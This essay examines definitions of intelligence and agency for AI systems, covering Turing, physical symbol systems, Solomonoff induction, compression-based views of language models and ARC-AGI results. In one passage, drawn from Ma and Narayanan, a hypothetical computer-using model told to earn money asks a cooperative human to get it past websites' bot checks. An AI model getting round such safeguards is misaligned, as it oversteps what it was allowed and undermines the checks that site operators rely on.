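# Intelligence as information processing or as power to act: defining agency for AI systems

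## The question and six test cases

Intelligence and agency are basic concepts in artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers have never agreed on a definition of either. There are two competing families of definitions of intelligence. On the informational view, intelligence is the ability to process information well, for instance by finding patterns or predicting what comes next, regardless of how the results are used. On the capability view, a system is more intelligent the wider the range of goals it can achieve in its surroundings, and good predictions count only as far as they help it achieve them. An agent, in the broadest sense, is a system that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. What acting requires is disputed, most sharply for systems without bodies. For example, is a program that proves theorems or answers questions in writing doing something, or only computing?

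A definition of intelligence does not settle what counts as agency. Someone who holds the informational view can grant that a perfect predictor is highly intelligent and still deny that it ever does anything. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose work is cited in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), defends the opposite combination and gave two of his papers on AI the title "AI as agency without intelligence". Power, the ability to change the world, differs from both intelligence and agency. It depends on tools, resources and position as well as on thinking, so a brilliant prisoner may have very little of it.

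### Inputs, outputs and what lies between

Most of the rival definitions start from the same simple picture. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define an agent as something that senses and interacts with an environment in a continuous loop: signals come in, signals go out, and what goes out alters what comes in afterwards. The environment is whatever the system receives inputs from and sends outputs to, physical or not. The rule by which the system chooses its next output is its policy. If x₁, x₂, … are the inputs and y₁, y₂, … the outputs, then at step t

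yₜ = π(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₜ)

where π is the policy. The environment responds with a new input, xₜ₊₁, and the cycle starts again. (If chance plays a part, π gives a probability for each possible output.)

The British mathematician Alan Turing described a simple example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A wheel makes a third of a turn every second unless someone outside holds it still with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. Two small tables describe the machine completely. The first gives the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting, and the second gives the state of the lamp for each position. The lever setting is the input, the lamp's state is the output, and the two tables together serve as the policy.

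In Turing's version the lamp does not affect the lever, so the loop is open. Suppose a bystander now pulls the lever whenever the lamp lights. The wheel turns until the lamp comes on and then stops. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but an observer could now describe it as a device that seeks the lit position. Definitions of agency differ on whether such a description is ever literally true, and on what would make it true.

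A bit, the unit of information, is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Turing measured a machine's storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of its number of possible states, which is the number of bits needed to identify one state if all are equally likely. The wheel has three states, so its capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The Manchester computer of his day had a capacity of about 165,000 bits. A bit counts the same whether it decides a coin toss or a war, because the measure doesn't depend on what the information is about or what it is useful for.

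An effector is a part through which a system changes its environment, such as a hand, a motor or a network connection. Part of the dispute is whether something that only carries symbols counts as an effector. This matters most for a language model, a program that learns to predict text, because its inputs and outputs are both text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that during training, the model receives a passage and guesses the next word, and a separate program then adjusts the strengths of the model's connections so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. A trained model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

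Much of what such systems work on belongs to a conceptual domain, a field of activity whose objects are abstract, such as mathematics, chess or program code. In an example from Turing, an interrogator with only a king asks by teleprinter what his opponent, who has a king and a rook, will play. Fifteen seconds later the opponent replies with rook to the eighth rank, checkmate. In correspondence chess, a typed line like this is the move itself, not just a report of it, and it ends the game without anyone touching a physical piece.

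### From Turing to the roboticists

That exchange comes from the imitation game, Turing's replacement for the question whether machines can think. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who tries to tell from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would still be wrong as often. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion bits of storage to play satisfactorily.

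Turing had the players communicate by typing because he wanted to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He thought artificial flesh would not make a thinking machine any more human in the respect that mattered, and that it would be as unfair to mark a machine down for its looks as to mark a man down for losing a race against an aeroplane. Players may boast of their strength or heroism as much as they like, because the interrogator has no right to ask for a practical demonstration. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* treats the paper as the successor to a 1947 talk and a 1948 report, neither of which was published in Turing's lifetime.

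He applied the same separation to learning. A machine taught as a child is taught would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, but Turing did not think this mattered much. He cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, as evidence that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. A machine without limbs could obey only intellectual orders, which might tell it, for example, which rule of logic to apply next. The machine Turing described in 1950 would therefore make choices even without a body, and he thought choices of this sort separate a brilliant reasoner from a footling one.

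Turing left physical abilities out of his test by choice, so the test does not prove that bodies don't matter. At the end of the paper, he could not say whether research should begin with something abstract like chess or with a machine that has the best sense organs money can buy, and he recommended trying both.

In 1976 Newell and Simon, two founders of AI research at Carnegie-Mellon University, made a bolder claim in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. They said an expression designates, or stands for, an object if having the expression lets the system change the object or lets the object affect what the system does. A file name designates a file because a computer that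 has the name can change the file or act on its contents. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Necessary* means that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and *sufficient* means that any such system, if it is large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence.

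People often cite the hypothesis as the classic statement of the informational view, and it is one when read as an account of how intelligence works. But Newell and Simon took the capability view of how to recognise intelligence. They explained general intelligent action as behaviour that, in any real situation, suits the system's own ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, and they wrote that we measure intelligence by the ability to achieve stated ends in spite of difficulties. They saw no conflict in holding both views, because the two address different questions. They also presented the hypothesis as an empirical one, which evidence might overturn.

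In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the roboticist Brooks (1990) called the hypothesis fundamentally flawed and argued that machines must connect to the world through sensors and motors instead of typed text.

The division has lasted. Ma and Narayanan describe two camps. Computational functionalists hold that intelligence is complex information processing in any material, while proponents of embodied cognition hold that an intelligent agent has to interact with the real world. Embodiment here means having a body that can sense and change the physical world. Its defenders often argue from grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. They say that without a body, the word "cup" connects only to other words. Ma and Narayanan agree that intelligence needs grounding but deny that this requires a body, since a digital environment with consistent rules can also connect symbols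 to something outside themselves. They acknowledge, more frankly than most contributors to this debate, that someone who defined the terms differently could reach a different conclusion.

### Why the answer matters

The definition of agency has practical effects once rules and safeguards depend on it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, understand agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and they argue that it brings risks of its own. In their example of a driverless taxi, a passenger names a destination and leaves every turn and emergency stop to the car, because a taxi that needed instructions for each would be useless. This delegation makes the car useful, but it also takes control away from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related point, as summarized in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,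 Risks, and Safeguards* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. The report notes that all current systems sometimes invent facts or write faulty code, but that agents work with more autonomy and people have less opportunity to step in before an error does harm.

Some guidance therefore treats agents separately. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents alone, with ten principles that include least privilege (a system gets only the access its task requires), interruptibility and human oversight. Anyone who applies such principles, or laws that define an AI agent, must first decide which systems they cover. A definition that requires a body would exclude a program with the password to a company's bank account, while one that requires only outputs that influence later inputs would include a very large number of simple devices.

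Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does and regards its actions as its own. In Keshet's view, language models fail this test because they map inputs to probable outputs, any meaning in their words derives from people, and drawing the next word at random from a list of probabilities is no more a choice than a throw of dice. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) warns that the word "agent" describes these systems in human terms, which can lead people to trust them too much and obscure who is accountable.

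These arguments may well be right about blame but of little use to a safety engineer. A program can wipe a database without committing itself to anything, and the engineer needs to know whether it can do that, regardless of who is responsible afterwards. A definition of agency that suits the courts may therefore be too strict for risk assessment, and one definition may not work for both.

### Six cases

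A definition is easiest to judge by what it includes and excludes. The six systems below differ in whether they have a body, whether their outputs come back to them as new inputs, and how much processing they do between input and output.

| Case | Input | Policy | Output | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Heating on below 19 °C, off above 21 °C | Signal to the heater | The room |
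| Robot arm | A start signal | The same stored movements every time | Movements of a welding tool | A production line |
| Text-only model | Typed messages | A language model | Text | The person typing |
| Computer-using model | Screenshots, file contents, error messages | The same language model | Clicks, keystrokes, commands | A computer and the internet |
| Theorem prover | A statement to prove, then the checker's replies | A learned search for proof steps | Attempted proofs | A proof checker |
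| Paralysed person | Sights, sounds, touch | A human mind | None | A hospital room |

The thermostat has almost no inner workings, but its loop is closed. It warms the room, and the warmer room makes it switch the heater off. If someone opens a window, it compensates.

The factory robot arm is the opposite case. It is strong enough to kill a person, but it welds the same points in the same order whether or not a car body is in front of it. Real arms use some feedback, since their motors correct small deviations from the planned path, but in the test case nothing that happens on the production line changes the path itself.

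The text-only model can only answer questions. It cannot search the web or run the code it writes. Its only feedback loop is the conversation, where the person's next message usually depends on the model's last answer. It affects the wider world only through readers who decide to act.

The computer-using model is the same language model with an added program that carries out some of its outputs as commands and returns the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that deletes a file and then can no longer open it, so that words like "file" and "delete" come to have consequences. The same work notes that this feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and that the model has no physical stake in the outcome because it cannot hurt itself. Ma and Narayanan imagine such a system being told to earn a sum of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small software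 tools online, compares the returns, and asks a cooperative human to get it past the checks that websites use to keep bots out.

The text-only model and the computer-using model share every connection strength, so a definition that separates them must rely on a difference outside the language model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the term "language agent" for a language model inside a larger architecture that allows long-term planning. Such architectures change how a system thinks as well as what it can reach. The program in the test case just passes on commands and results, and adds no planning of its own, so that the two systems differ only in what they can reach.

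The theorem prover works entirely within a conceptual domain. It submits a proof to a proof-checking program such as Lean, which either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. The prover uses that report in its next attempt. No human reads anything until the work is finished, and the only physical effects are warm processors and changes to computer memory. Yet the prover's environment is very strict, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step, however persuasive it may sound.

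The last case is a person in a hospital bed who is fully conscious and understands the conversation in the room but cannot move at all, even to spell words by blinking. Unlike Helen Keller, who could answer her teacher, this person has no way to respond. But the person can still decide to add 48 and 67 and work out that the sum is 115. Philosophers call something done intentionally with the mind alone a mental action. If the addition is an action, then at least one kind of action needs no effector.

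## Intelligence as induction: prediction, compression and learning efficiency

In the strongest version of the informational view, intelligence is induction, the kind of information processing that infers what has not been observed from what has. A child does this when working out the past tense of a new verb. In this view, understanding a language, diagnosing an illness and doing science all consist of finding a pattern and continuing it correctly. A system that could do this for every pattern would be perfectly intelligent, regardless of how its answers were used.

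### Hume, Goodman and Solomonoff

The philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that induction cannot be justified without circular reasoning. People expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because a world whose regularities stop tonight involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because treating the fact that it has held so far as evidence that it will continue to hold already relies on induction. Hume concluded that people reason this way out of habit.

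In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a further problem, which affects even those who trust induction. Suppose we call something "grue" if it is green and examined before the year 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports two predictions about an emerald dug up in 2101, that it will be green and that it will be blue. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before 2100, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". Goodman answered that we rightly prefer words with a long record of use in successful predictions.

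The observations alone never pick out one hypothesis, so every learner has to prefer some hypotheses to others. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a general rule for doing so: keep every hypothesis that fits, and give more weight to the simpler ones. Write the observations as a string x of 0s and 1s. A hypothesis is a computer program, and it fits if its output begins with x. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^−ℓ, which is also the chance of producing it by tossing a coin ℓ times. The total weight of the fitting programs is

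M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. If a program that prints "green" for every emerald is 100 bits long, and one that also contains a date and a second colour is 130 bits long, the first gets 2³⁰ (about a billion) times the weight of the second.

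Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, give a version in which each program q is itself a predictor that assigns probabilities. The mixture is then S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x). Since this sum includes the term for any particular q, and no term is negative, S(x) is at least 2^−ℓ(q) q(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The negative logarithm of a probability measures surprise in bits. The mixture's total surprise therefore exceeds q's by at most ℓ(q) bits, however long the sequence is. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a million observations well, the mixture's extra surprise is at most a thousandth of a bit per observation on average. The bound holds for every sequence and requires no assumption that the future resembles the past. Hume's doubt remains in another form, though, because if no program predicts the world well, the mixture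 may not either.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's rule. Finding the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, but some programs run forever without printing it, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell in advance which programs will stop. Running more programs for longer raises the total towards M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. The length of the shortest program for a string cannot be computed either. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows that no computable function stays within any fixed number of bits of it.

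The rule also depends on the programming language. A program that translates one general-purpose language into another has some fixed length c, so switching languages adds at most c bits to the length of any program. Gurevich points out that c can be as large as one likes, though people often treat it as harmless. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the shortest program that prints them in an ordinary language will almost certainly be about a million bits long. If you then add a short command to the language that prints exactly this string, the program shrinks to a few bits.

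This dependence on language brings back Goodman's "grue" problem. In a language whose basic terms are "grue" and "bleen", the program that predicts blue emeralds after 2100 is shorter than the one that predicts green. Enough data would normally outweigh the choice of language, but both programs make the same predictions about every emerald examined before 2100. Solomonoff's rule therefore doesn't show that "green" is the better word. It moves Goodman's problem into the choice of language and guarantees that a poor choice adds no more than c bits to the total loss. This bound is an advance, but someone still has to choose the language, and the usual advice is to pick one with as little built into it as possible.

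### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

The same logarithm connects prediction with file size. If a predictor assigns probability p to the symbol that actually comes next, storing that symbol takes −log₂ p bits. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to each of two symbols needs one bit per symbol. One that assigns 0.9 to the correct symbol every time needs about 0.152 bits per symbol, or about 152 bits for 1,000 binary symbols. Overconfidence makes the file larger. If the predictor assigns 0.9 to the symbol it favors and is right nine times in ten, the 1,000 symbols take about 469 bits. If it assigns 0.99 and is right just as often, they take about 677.

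Arithmetic coding can compress a long message to an average of 0.152 bits per symbol, even though no single symbol can take up a fraction of a bit in a file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the actual symbol's part and repeats the process on that part for each later symbol. Delétang and colleagues give the example of encoding the word "AIXI". The letter A has probability 0.45 and narrows the interval to between 0 and 0.45. The letter I then narrows it to 60% of that, from 0.09 to 0.36. After all four letters, the seven binary digits 0101010 are enough to identify the final interval. The width of that interval is the product of the four probabilities, and specifying a number inside an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits. A decoder with the same predictor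 can make the same divisions and recover the letters.

It also seems possible to turn a compressor into a predictor. One can add each possible next symbol to the file in turn, compress the result, and assign probability 2^−k to a symbol that adds k bits to the compressed file. Delétang and colleagues used this method with gzip, a common compression program, to complete the right-hand half of photographs. The completions were much noisier than those from Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model.

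In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) explain why this direction works less well. They prove that a next-symbol predictor and a compressor are interchangeable, to within 2 bits per message, if the compressor preserves order. This means that the codes for two messages come in the same dictionary order as the messages themselves. Arithmetic coding preserves order, but other methods need not. Without this condition, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes that they exist.

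Good prediction always yields good compression, but an excellent compressor may be useless for prediction. Suppose every file consists of a long scrambled string followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor has access to the whole file, so it can store only the key and regenerate the rest. A predictor reads from left to right and reaches the scrambled string first. It has no feasible way to work out the key, so it has to treat every symbol in the string as random. Prediction is the better candidate for what intelligence means on the informational view.

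### Language models as compressors

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed testing machines through conversation. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces a rival tradition, which tests machines by how well they compress text. Mahoney proposed such a test in 1999, and since 2006 the Hutter Prize has rewarded programs for compressing part of Wikipedia. Language models fit this tradition because their training reduces the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. This average is the number of bits per word that the model would need to store the text using arithmetic coding.

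Delétang and colleagues tested how far this ability extends beyond text. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces for the language models but gave the standard compression programs the uncut files. Chinchilla had been trained almost entirely on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

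| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small model trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) The small model more than doubled the size of the images, while the large one compressed them better than PNG did, despite not having trained on pictures, apparently because it picked up the pattern within each short piece. Later work suggests this ability has limits. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to a wider range of recordings and found that FLAC compressed better in nearly every case. On 8-bit recordings of birds, for example,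 FLAC shrank the files about sixfold and the language model about fourfold.

Language models clearly compress text better than standard programs do. A model might do well on old text because it has memorised it, so Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, used news articles published a year after the tested models were released. The common program zstd compressed the articles from 8 bits per byte to 2.47, and Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, compressed them to 0.60. The same model reached only 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote largely in invented words.

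These figures leave out the size of the model, which the decoder also needs. When Greene counted the connection strengths, even the smallest Qwen3 model needed about 4,800 bits per byte for the news sample, and it would beat zstd only on collections larger than about 2.9 gigabytes. With Chinchilla's connection strengths included, a gigabyte of data becomes about 140 gigabytes. Greene describes a method that avoids transmitting the connection strengths. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text, both models train on it, the sender encodes the second batch with the improved model, and so on. The total length of the message is the sum of the prediction errors made along the way.

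If prediction is intelligence, better compressors should also do better on other tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and measured how many bits per character each model needed for recent web pages, code and papers. The relationship between bits per character and benchmark scores was nearly linear, with a correlation of about −0.95 in each area. For code, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, later found a logarithmic curve instead. The link is strong in both studies, but it is awkward evidence for the informational view because Huang and colleagues used benchmark scores as their measure of intelligence, and justified this with Legg and Hutter's definition, which is about achieving goals. Their result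 shows that good predictors tend to be capable, but it can't show whether intelligence is the prediction or the capability.

In the newest and boldest statement of this view, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Pachocki proposes log-perplexity, a model's average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word), as a shared measure for the industry. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives some of the figures, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

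Two of these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is only compression. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and predicted text hardly any better. Most of the progress in between came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. Pachocki accepts part of this, writing in a list of limitations that Mint's *Explained* quotes that having a model write out its reasoning greatly increases what it can do without changing its perplexity.

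### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

In Greene's second method, every mistake a learner makes while learning adds to the length of the file. If two learners end up equally good, the one that got there faster produces the shorter file. The French AI researcher François Chollet made this speed central to his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given the learner's prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has practised. Skill by itself is no evidence of intelligence, because enough data can produce it. A program that reaches a certain strength at chess after fifty million games is less intelligent, by this standard, than a person who reaches it after five hundred.

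Chollet wrote the definition in terms of shortest programs. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program that prints s, and H(s|t) the length when the program may also read t. The difficulty of generalising from training to a task is then

H(solution | best training solution) / H(solution)

which is the share of the solution that training does not supply. It is near 0 if practice already contains the answer and near 1 if it contains none of it. Gurevich objects that the ratio is meaningless without a fixed programming language. If the two lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, for the same task. He doesn't think this does much harm, since Chollet's approach does not really rest on the formula. He also doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiency.

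To measure intelligence in this sense, Chollet designed puzzles that require only what people know from early childhood about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. In the first two versions of his test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. This task is almost pure induction, and AI systems have now largely mastered it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. On December 4, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% in its ARC-AGI-2 contest, the threshold for a Grand Prize that nobody had won before. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen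 KI ARC Prize* (2026), Yi-Chia Chen won that prize with a system that used open-source AI, had no internet access and scored 91.25%. The best score a year earlier was 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that testers score each level by dividing the number of actions a capable first-time human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Human players solved all 135 games, while the leading models of the time scored below 1%.

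Scores then rose quickly. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the December results, the company Tufa Labs won the contest for open systems with 72.56%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter from its provider.

The surrounding software greatly affects these scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which deleted its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% with two settings that preserved the reasoning and summarised older material. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like these but rules out software written for the test. An earlier result shows why. With a hand-made program around it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the program's designers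 knew and 0% on one they did not, so the high score reflected what the designers had worked out about the game.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means that a system learns unfamiliar games in about as few moves as a capable person, but it doesn't show that the system is as intelligent as a person by Chollet's definition. The test counts only moves, not computation or earlier training. The models have read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, and they may also have practised on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games that The Decoder describes, Opus 5 compared much less favourably with its predecessor than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Nobody yet has a good way to account for a language model's earlier experience when scoring it, so the half of the definition that deals with efficiency remains mostly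 untested.

### A predictor with no goals

Critics of the informational view often object that a perfect predictor with no goals would do nothing on its own. It could correctly answer what will happen if a dam breaks, but it would have no preference between predicting the flood and never being asked another question. The critics compare such a system to a very good reference book, and argue that intelligence is something a creature uses to get what it needs.

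The usual reply is that the predictor already contains the hard part of an agent. If it can also give the consequences of any action described to it, a short extra program can list the available actions, run the predictor on each, and pick the one whose predicted outcome scores best on some measure. The extra program contains no knowledge of the world. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is built in roughly this way around Solomonoff's mixture. Gurevich quotes the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins making a similar point, that an intelligent machine needs a model of the world but will have motives only if its designers deliberately add them.

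The reply works for a perfect predictor with unlimited time, but real systems face two difficulties. First, ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ plans, too many for any computer to check, so choosing which plans to consider also takes a good deal of intelligence. Second, records of what happened are an unreliable guide to what would happen if someone intervened. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down does not cause any. A system that has only observed may confuse correlation with causation, while one that can act can test the difference by pushing the needle.

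Goals also affect what a limited predictor should learn. A bit saved on punctuation improves its training score as much as a bit saved on the crucial step of a proof. This may be why small improvements in log-perplexity late in training can accompany very large improvements in ability.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much better prediction contributes to progress in AI capability. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compares their scores on a general capability index with the log-perplexity of their base models. Among models whose base models predicted equally well, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half the pace of progress (the 95% range is 35% to 75%) did not depend on better base prediction. The sample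 is small and may not represent the strongest closed models, but the result suggests that calling prediction "the hard part" is an overstatement, and that turning predictions into solutions may be as large a job as making them.

A predictor without goals can still be intelligent, just as a chess master who stops playing still has the ability to play. If intelligence is an ability, a system can have it without using it, so the objection concerns the predictor's agency rather than its intelligence.

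### The six cases as predictors

By this standard the thermostat has no intelligence, because it only compares the temperature with two thresholds and never changes its behaviour with experience. A model that learned how fast the room cools and switched the heater on before the temperature fell would have a little intelligence. The robot arm, like the thermostat, has none, however strong it is.

The text-only model and the computer-using model have the same weights, so they make the same predictions from the same input. By this standard they are equally intelligent, although only one of them can transfer money out of a bank account. The computer-using model will learn more in a day because error messages show where it went wrong, but Chollet's definition adjusts for differences in experience. GPT-5.6 Sol can score 7.8% or 38.3% depending on what it is allowed to remember, so a comparison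 can also depend on whether we attribute intelligence to the model alone or to the model together with its memory. The program added in the test case supplies no memory, so the two models remain equally intelligent.

The view that intelligence is induction is most convincing in the case of a paralysed person who follows a conversation and predicts how each sentence will end. On this view, doing so counts as full intelligence, even though the person produces no output.

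The theorem prover is the hardest case for the view that intelligence is induction. Whether a proof is valid follows from the axioms, so a predictor with unlimited computing power could always predict the checker's verdict, and a new theorem would contain no information in the sense of −log₂ p. Yet finding a proof can take centuries. The view can explain this difficulty only by including limits on computation, as Mazor and colleagues do when they require their predictors to run in a feasible time. For a limited reasoner the next step of a proof is uncertain, and a prover that has learned from thousands of earlier proofs which steps tend to succeed is doing induction. Its intelligence lies in guessing well where to look for a proof, which the checker then checks for validity.

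## Association, habit and goal-directed action

Solomonoff's ideal learner weighs every hypothesis that fits the evidence. Associationism, an older theory, explains learning by a much simpler mechanism, the association. An association is a learned link by which one thing calls up or predicts another, as lightning makes people expect thunder. Associationists hold that most thinking, and perhaps all of it, consists of such links.

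### From Hume to conditioning

Hume, who traced induction to habit, named three relations that lead the mind from one idea to the next: resemblance, closeness in space or time, and cause and effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, associationism appealed to him and his successors because they wanted experience to account for as much of the mind as possible, and a theory with only one mental process leaves little that has to be innate.

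An association is not a belief, since "salt" can always bring "pepper" to mind for someone who has no opinion about either. Argument cannot remove an association. If you vomit after eating a fish dish, its smell will make you queasy even after you learn that somebody had poisoned that one serving. Associationists recognise two ways to weaken an association. In extinction, one thing repeatedly appears without the other. In counterconditioning, something that used to come with pleasure now comes with pain, or the reverse.

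The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov sounded a bell when he gave dogs meat powder, until the bell alone made them salivate. Psychologists call this classical conditioning. The dogs' salivation had no effect on whether the meat arrived. In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike, for example, put cats in boxes they could escape only by lifting a lever. According to his law of effect (1911), a response becomes more likely in a situation if satisfaction follows it there, and less likely if discomfort does.

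### Learning from surprise

Pairing two things often isn't enough to link them. In experiments that the psychologist Leon Kamin published in 1969, rats first learned that a light predicted a shock. Kamin then played a sound together with the light before every shock. When the rats later heard the sound alone, they showed no sign of having learned that it predicted anything, because the light had blocked learning about the sound.

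In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule in which animals learn only from surprise:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between a cue and an outcome, and ΔV is its change on one trial. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The learning rate is the product of α, which depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β, which depends on the outcome. With αβ = 0.3 and λ = 1, the link between a light and the shock that always follows it strengthens as follows.

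| Trial | Strength before | Error (λ − ΣV) | Change | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

After n trials the light's strength is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is about 0.972 after ten. If the sound is then added, the remaining error is only 0.028, so each cue gains less than 0.009 on the next trial. The sound's strength cannot exceed 0.014, half of that error, however long training continues. If light and sound had appeared together from the start, each would have ended up near 0.5.

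Language model training has the same form. If the model gave probability p to the word that came next, training raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the model changes very little when p is close to 1.

Because the rule adds strengths together, it can't learn to predict some patterns. Suppose that a light or a sound alone means a shock, but the two together mean safety. Their strengths, each near 1, add up to a prediction near 2 when the correct prediction is 0. John Pearce's 1987 theory avoids this error by letting the animal treat the combination as a separate cue.

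### Associations and hypotheses

After Kamin's experiment, a learner that weighed hypotheses would be unsure whether the sound predicts shocks, because "only the light predicts shocks" and "either the light or the sound predicts shocks" both fit everything the rat has experienced. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't represent this uncertainty. It gives the blocked sound a strength near zero, just as it does for a sound that the rat has heard a hundred times with no shock.

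*Contrasting associative and statistical theories of contingency judgments* compares the rule with causal model theory, which explains blocking by learners' reasoning about what causes what. In this account, two possible causes of one effect compete to explain it, but two effects of one cause don't compete, since a fever doesn't make a rash any less a sign of measles. The rule contains only cues and outcomes, so it treats both cases alike.

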